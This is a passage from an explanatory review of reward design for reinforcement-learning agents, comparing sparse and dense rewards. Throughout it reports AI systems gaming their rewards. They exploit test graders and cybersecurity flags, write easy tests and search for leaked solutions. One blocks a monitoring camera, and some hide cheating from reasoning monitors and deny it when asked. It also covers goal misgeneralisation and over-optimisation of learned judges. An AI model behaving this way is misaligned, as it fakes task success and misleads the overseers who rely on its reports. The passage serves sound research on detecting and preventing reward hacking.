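It's less clear that the dense reward in ERA helped specifically with new tasks. Chen and colleagues compared the rewards only on the held-back instructions, so the agent may have improved on all tasks, not just new ones. Another of their comparisons hints that dense rewards do help with new tasks. They trained the same starting model with VAGEN, an earlier method without dense rewards. It reached 66% on familiar types of chore, close to ERA's 69%, but only 33% on new types, compared with ERA's 60%. However, VAGEN also estimates future reward differently, and changing how ERA does this could lower its score by up to 12 points.

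In the SA-VLA experiment, training on success alone, a sparse reward, made the robot worse at coping with altered layouts, while training with the dense reward left it about as good as before. Pan and colleagues suggest that with the sparse reward, the robot came to rely on visual cues that stop working when the camera moves. A special exploration method brought the final score to 83.75%, only half a percentage point above the starting model. The experiment used only two random seeds, and the training data included a few examples of the altered layouts, so the conditions weren't entirely new.

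### A comparison in which other things changed

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained language models to handle airline customers' requests by looking up and changing records in a database. The sparse reward depended only on whether the final database was correct. The dense reward gave 1 point for a tool call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database, with small penalties for errors and repeated calls.

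The test used 50 tasks that were not in the training set, with four attempts at each. These are the results for the larger of two models. MT-GRPO is a version of GRPO that can also compare attempts turn by turn:

| Training method | Reward | Training steps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 58.0% |
| GRPO | Sparse | 480 | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO | Sparse | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO | Dense | 187 | 54.0% |
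| Revised method | Recalibrated dense | Not stated | 69.5% |

In the two MT-GRPO rows, the sparse run scores 14 points higher than the dense run on new tasks, but the rewards may explain only part of this gap. The sparse run also had a learning rate three times as high, so each update changed the model more. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap to this difference, which leaves only about 4 points for the rewards. Their estimate is uncertain because they don't report a dense run at the higher learning rate.

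The runs also differed in length, which probably affected the results. The smaller model's performance fell significantly after step 70 when it was trained with the sparse reward. The larger model's sparse result comes from step 60, while its dense run continued for 187 steps. The GRPO run also used a sparse reward and did no better than the dense run.

The researchers found a fault in the first dense reward. Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so rewarding them gave the agent no information about how to succeed. When an attempt failed, the penalty also outweighed the small reward for a lookup, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed. The researchers stopped rewarding lookups, penalised unnecessary changes to the database and reduced the weight of the final outcome. The resulting agent beat the best agent trained with a sparse reward by 1.5 percentage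 points, or three of the 200 test attempts.

A fair comparison of sparse and dense rewards needs the same starting model, training tasks and algorithm for both. It's better to tune the learning rate separately for each reward, with the same computing budget, since a rate that suits one may be too high or too low for the other. Researchers also need one rule for when to stop training, several random seeds, and a common test of success. They have to report results on both familiar and new tasks to distinguish better generalisation from faster learning.

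In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave web agents a sparse reward of 1 for completing a task on a website and 0 otherwise. They didn't train an agent with a dense reward for comparison, although Modecrua and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that sparse rewards work better for web agents. The agents trained on 647 tasks and were tested on 165 others from the same five sites. A small Qwen model succeeded on 6.1% of the test tasks at first, 20.0% after imitating demonstrations and 33.9% after reinforcement learning. A Llama model rose from 8.5% to 44.8%, but it started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that another team had released.

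These results show that a success-only reward can improve performance on new tasks in familiar websites. They also show that the improvement depends on early successes, because the Qwen model got slightly worse when the team skipped the demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on the software development site but fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum site.

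### Changing only the reward

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, controlled the comparison much more tightly. Their agent handles requests from a shop's customers. For each random seed, they collected a single batch of attempts, scored it with different rewards, and updated a copy of the same model once with each. The copies therefore learned from identical experience. This table gives their average scores on new requests, based on checks of the final database:

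| Reward used for the update | Score |
|---|---|
| No update | 0.522 |
| 1 for complete success, 0 otherwise | 0.484 |
| Share of database changes made correctly, credited to every turn | 0.563 |
| The same score rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.560 |
| The same score, credited to the turns where progress occurred | 0.510 |
| The same score, credited to random turns | 0.513 |

The sparse reward made the model worse on new tasks, and partial credit made it better. Partial credit worked almost as well with only three levels, probably because its main benefit is letting the model learn from groups of attempts that all fail. But crediting the turns where the database improved worked no better than crediting random turns.

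Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the task works. Before the agent can exchange an item, it has to find the customer, the order and the replacement product. These lookups don't change the database, so in 98% of attempts all the visible progress came in one turn. A successful attempt needs five to eight tool calls, and a reward for visible progress gives most of them no credit. Spreading the credit over every turn also reinforces the lookups.

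In Vastola and Rajan's terms, the best reward here is dense in space but sparse in time, which fits their finding that sparsity in space does more harm. However, the experiment covers only the first update, and a reward that helps at first may not lead to the best agent after thousands of updates. The researchers limited it to one update because each agent would then start collecting different experience.

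Partial credit also helped in a longer experiment on fixing software bugs. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that initially fixed 4% of bugs reached only 4.2% when its reward required every test to pass, but 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. Rewards based on tests written by two other models led to 7.2% and 9.3%, so partial credit helped much more when it was accurate.

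Rewards for intermediate steps have a less consistent effect, which depends on the learning algorithm. The same guide compares three reward schedules in a text adventure game, where the untrained model succeeded 29% of the time:

| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

With the middle schedule, PPO learned nothing useful, while RLOO, another standard algorithm, did as well as it did with the densest schedule. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar reversal on ALFWorld. Replacing an outcome reward with a process reward raised the success rate by 0.8 points with GRPO and 6.2 points with DAPO, but lowered it by 3.4 points with RLOO. A result from one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about sparse and dense rewards in general.

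The choice of training tasks can matter as much as the reward. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, an ALFWorld agent trained only on picking up and placing objects completed 63% of new tasks of that kind. An agent trained on four other kinds of task completed 82% of the new pick-and-place tasks, probably because it had learned to search rooms and handle objects in more varied ways.

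### When several goals fit the same reward

An agent can also fail on a new task because it has learned the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in the standard game is always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, trained agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

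This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that the designer didn't intend. The reward function contained no mistake, but the coin was at the end of the level in every training level. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end therefore earn the same return, so the reward can't determine which one training produces. That depends on other things, such as which goal is easier for the network to learn.

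A denser reward doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for getting closer to the coin, using minus the distance from its position x:

r = −|x − c|

Because c = e during training, this is the same as −|x − e|, and both goals still fit the reward equally well. A bonus for every step to the right would be worse, because it would favour the wrong goal once the coin moved. A dense reward can remove the ambiguity only if pursuing the two goals would earn different rewards somewhere in training.

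More levels don't help either if the coin is at the end of all of them. Some levels have to put the coin elsewhere, so that reaching the coin and reaching the end wall require different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, agents ran past it less often, and even less often as that share increased. A goal language makes this kind of variation easier to produce. One task can ask the agent to approach the coin and the next can ask it to approach the end wall in the same level, so the agent has to pay attention to the goal. But the designer may overlook other coincidences. If a generator always puts spheres on the upper floor, for example, an agent told to find a sphere may learn to go upstairs.

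A curriculum can train an agent more often on the few levels that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. When such levels are rare, an agent can earn nearly the maximum average return while pursuing the wrong goal. But it does badly on those levels, so a curriculum that selects tasks by regret, the agent's shortfall on each task, will choose them more often. In their grid worlds, such curricula made goal misgeneralisation less common but didn't always prevent it. AdA's most successful curriculum also selected tasks by estimated regret, although the Adaptive Agents Team used it to speed up learning and improve adaptation.

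Success rates alone don't show whether an agent failed because it lacked skill or because it pursued the wrong goal. A robot that drops the right object and a robot that delivers the wrong one both score 0. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted agents that reached the end without the coin separately from agents that died or got stuck. The comparisons in ERA and SA-VLA rely on success rates, so they show that dense rewards led to fewer failures on some new tasks, but not what caused the remaining failures.

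## How each kind of reward can be satisfied without doing the task

In reward hacking, an agent earns high reward without doing what the designer intended, because the reward function allows it. The agent that ran past the coin failed in a different way, by learning the wrong goal from a correct reward function.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* formally defines a training reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the return under it but lowers the return under the true reward, which measures what the designer really wants. When the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, nearly every imperfect reward is hackable. The exceptions are rewards that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the useless case in which all policies get the same return under one of the two rewards. Potential-based shaping is safe in this sense because it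 preserves the ranking, but most hand-written guidance, test suites and trained judges are not. The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, so experiments are needed to find out how often training leads to one.

### Shaped rewards and the boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, but their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

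DeepMind (2020) classes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. The bicycle that rode in circles had the same problem. After watching the boat, a designer could easily fix its reward by counting each target only once, or by using progress round the course as a potential, so that a full circle earns nothing.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how often people with training in reinforcement learning write faulty rewards. They gave 30 participants, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this task consists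 of just four numbers:

| State of the agent | Sparse reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the states from worst to best, but the agent maximizes its total reward, not the reward for a single step. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever and never eat. If the agent stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on every step that it isn't thirsty, while walking to the food risks thirst on the way, with a penalty of 1 per step.

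Sixteen of the 30 final rewards failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. Checking only the layout with adjacent corners would therefore have missed at least 11 faulty rewards. While 83% of participants talked about how good each state was, only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

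Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of those algorithms, a participant's discarded reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, compared with 1,031 for the submitted reward. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, the ranking of rewards under one learning rate or discount factor was almost unrelated to their ranking under another, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. A developer who changes the algorithm may therefore have to recheck old shaped rewards.

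The study used one toy task, and an engineer with weeks to spend would probably catch more mistakes. But its reward had only four numbers, far fewer than the 20 or more in ManiSkill's reward for cabinet doors. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, so shaping was unnecessary, yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards. In a comparison of 107 rewards, the sparse one was best for two of the four algorithms tested.

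### Tests that a wrong program can pass

A success condition gives no reward for partial progress, so an agent can't keep collecting reward without finishing the task. But a program can only check evidence of success, and an agent can sometimes produce that evidence without doing the task. A unit test, for instance, runs a piece of software on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. If three tests check a sorting function on three lists, a function that sorts only those lists earns the same reward as one that sorts any list. Similarly, cybersecurity exercises often hide a secret string, called a flag, in a system that the agent should break into. The grader checks only the string, so an agent that gets it some other way earns the same reward.

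Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a training task. One said, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". This remained a top priority even though models had become better behaved over the previous year.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, counted exploits by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass had to be an exploit. When they changed a single test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. On puzzles with contradictory tests, switching from a loose prompt to a strict one cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, though another OpenAI model, o3, still passed 33% under the strict prompt.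 Hiding the tests brought exploits on the software tasks close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

A model can't pass these tasks honestly, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks that a model can solve honestly, such as analysing logs, and found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs across 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, had a rate of 0.6%. All of their training after the base model differs, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that training with a rule-based reward doesn't stop a model from exploiting other graders later.

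Cheating rates are higher on some cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. The strictest instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions meant to stop them. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on similar tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). They cheated on 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

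The newest figures vary even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Its November 2026 rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the tracker's rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Developers can evidently train models that seldom cheat on tasks like these.

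Low rates of hacking may not hold on harder tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems. In Thaman's tests, models that used almost no exploits on standard tasks used more on harder versions. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui gave recent models difficult tasks from three large software projects, after removing every trace of the official solutions. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes models learn this habit in training environments that leak the answer, but did not test that explanation.

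The way developers train on sparse rewards is another reason to expect exploits on hard tasks. Suppose a model can't yet solve a task honestly, but one attempt in 64 gets past the grader by an exploit. GRPO reinforces that attempt over the 63 honest failures, so everything the model learns from the task favours the exploit. The developer has to look at how the model passed, because a check on difficulty wouldn't catch this. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees look for one pass in 64 in a good new task.

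### When a judge's score rises and quality falls

Learned rewards also have loopholes, and an agent can find ones that nobody has noticed. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot trained on human judgements of video clips. It put its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

More commonly, a learned reward fails gradually. The reward model has learned from a limited set of examples, and it scores some behaviour too high and some too low. Training favours behaviour that scores well, which includes both good behaviour and behaviour that the reward model overrates. At first, most of the rise in score reflects real improvement. As the agent gets better, real improvements become harder to find, and more of each further rise comes from the reward model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

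Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

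They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point with d, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the judge scores highest. For this method, the change in the gold score closely followed:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how useful the judge is at first and β how quickly its errors take over. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β:

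| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak but did not remove the decline.

DeepSeek's researchers saw the same pattern in 2025 when they trained R1 with the learned helpfulness reward. The reward rose while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell, so they used that reward only briefly. Agrawal and colleagues saw a milder case in 2026, when their process scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

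To stop training when true quality peaks, a developer has to measure it along the way, usually with fresh human judgements or a separate test. That is manageable for one task. If one agent trains on a thousand tasks with the same judge, quality will probably peak at a different time for each task, depending on how accurate the judge is on it, so any single stopping point will be too late for some tasks and too early for others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests using learned rewards to help an agent learn, not to specify what it should maximise.

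### More rewards than anyone can inspect

For a single task, a hand-written shaped reward is probably the most likely of the three to contain a loophole, because it has the most parts that can conflict with the goal. Its failures also tend to be visible, since anyone who watches a boat circle a lagoon can tell that something is wrong. By contrast, a false pass on a software test looks the same as a real one in the training statistics, and an over-optimised answer may look good to people as well as score well with the judge.

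That advantage disappears when nobody can watch every agent on every task. Suppose 1% of a developer's rewards have a serious loophole, independently of one another. The chance that a set of 50 has none is about 60%, but for a set of 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. Checking 100 rewards at random would still miss all the faulty ones 37% of the time. How much people have to inspect, and how far one fault spreads, then matter more than how often each kind of reward fails:

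| Kind of reward | What people have to inspect | Reach of one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward for each task | Every formula and trained agent | Usually one task |
| Separate success test for each task | Every test and a sample of passes | Usually one task |
| Goal language | The basic tests, about 200 in XLand | Every goal that uses the faulty test |
| Learned judge | Its scores on labelled attempts | Possibly every task |

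Rewards defined in a goal language are the least prone to this problem, because a small team can examine 200 predicates but not the 10¹⁸ goals built from them. Correct predicates can still combine into a goal that an agent meets in an unwanted way. For example, the XLand agent that kept lifting and dropping a sphere satisfied its goal exactly as written. The advantage of having few predicates to check doesn't extend to most language-model tasks, whose graders check documents, programs and websites that no short list of predicates can describe.

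*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with deliberately planted loopholes and found that how often a model exploited them in one setting didn't predict how often it did so in another, even for loopholes of the same type. Spot checks on behaviour therefore don't solve the problem either. A flawed task can also lead a model to hack other tasks. In experiments on about 750 coding problems, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

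Kouremetis cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts, far below the 37.1% of passes in the new study. The models and conditions differed, but a low figure from a light audit is weak evidence that a set of graders is sound. Preventing exploits can take less work than inspecting for them. Thaman reduced exploits by 88% with simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to files that the task didn't need, and the models solved as many tasks as before. A single change of that kind can cover every task that shares the environment.

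### Rewarding approved steps

Some safety researchers want to change what the reward measures instead of repairing each check. An outcome reward reinforces whatever leads to a good result, including strategies that nobody foresaw. If the reward instead depends on whether a person, or a model trained to imitate one, approves of each step, it gives the agent no incentive to follow a plan that the overseer would find strange.

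*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that language models can reach right answers through bad reasoning. Models trained only on final answers solved about as many school mathematics problems as those trained on steps, with less labelling. Among solutions with the correct answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from 14.0% for the previous best method to 3.4% for the paper's method. Reaching the lower rate required feedback on steps, or a learned reward that imitated such feedback. The experiment concerns honest mistakes, not deliberate exploits, so it supports the safety argument only indirectly.

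Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested the argument directly with a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent maximises its return, which includes the rewards for all later steps. MONA leaves out those later rewards and adds the overseer's opinion of how useful the action looks for the future. With rₜ as the reward at step t, the agent maximises:

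rₜ + approvalₜ

The overseer can look ahead when judging an action, but later outcomes never reinforce earlier actions. The agent therefore has no incentive to use one step to set up an exploit for the next, unless the overseer approves of the set-up.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a function, then wrote the function, and was rewarded if the function passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, the tests had to look useful to the overseer, and the model didn't learn to make them easy. In a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera checked for extra boxes. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. In both cases, the overseer could prevent the exploit without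 recognising it, because it saw no reason to approve the step that made the exploit possible.

Critics reply that every scored step gives the agent one more thing to exploit. The small model that Palandye and colleagues rewarded for correct steps got more answers right than the answer-only model but produced fewer logically sound solutions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding agent whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). After enough training, the agent still cheated but no longer wrote about it, so the step reward had mainly made the cheating harder to detect.

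Supporters of step approval can answer that this agent was still earning an outcome reward for cheating, and that the penalty only taught it to hide the cheating. MONA would remove the incentive to cheat where an exploit takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't help where the agent can exploit the reward within a single step, but they argue that an overseer can notice such exploits more easily than plans spread over many steps.

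The other objection is that an agent trained on approval can't go far beyond what its overseer understands. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from wins and losses, played a strong move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. An overseer who scored each move might have trained AlphaGo not to play it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial reply. When learned judges chose among many solutions to competition mathematics problems, a judge trained on people's labels of each step picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained on final answers, so feedback on steps doesn't always reduce performance. But people can follow those solutions line by line, so the result doesn't address the tasks the objection is about, which are too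 hard for people to follow.

Many process rewards in current use lack the safety property that this debate is about. A dense reward that scores each step by the probability that it leads to a correct final answer still reinforces steps that set up an exploit, if the exploit passes the final check. MONA's protection depends on approval based on the overseer's own understanding of the task, and people can't give that for every step of a million tasks. A trained model would have to approve most steps, and an agent that trains against it for long enough can over-optimise its approval like any other learned reward.
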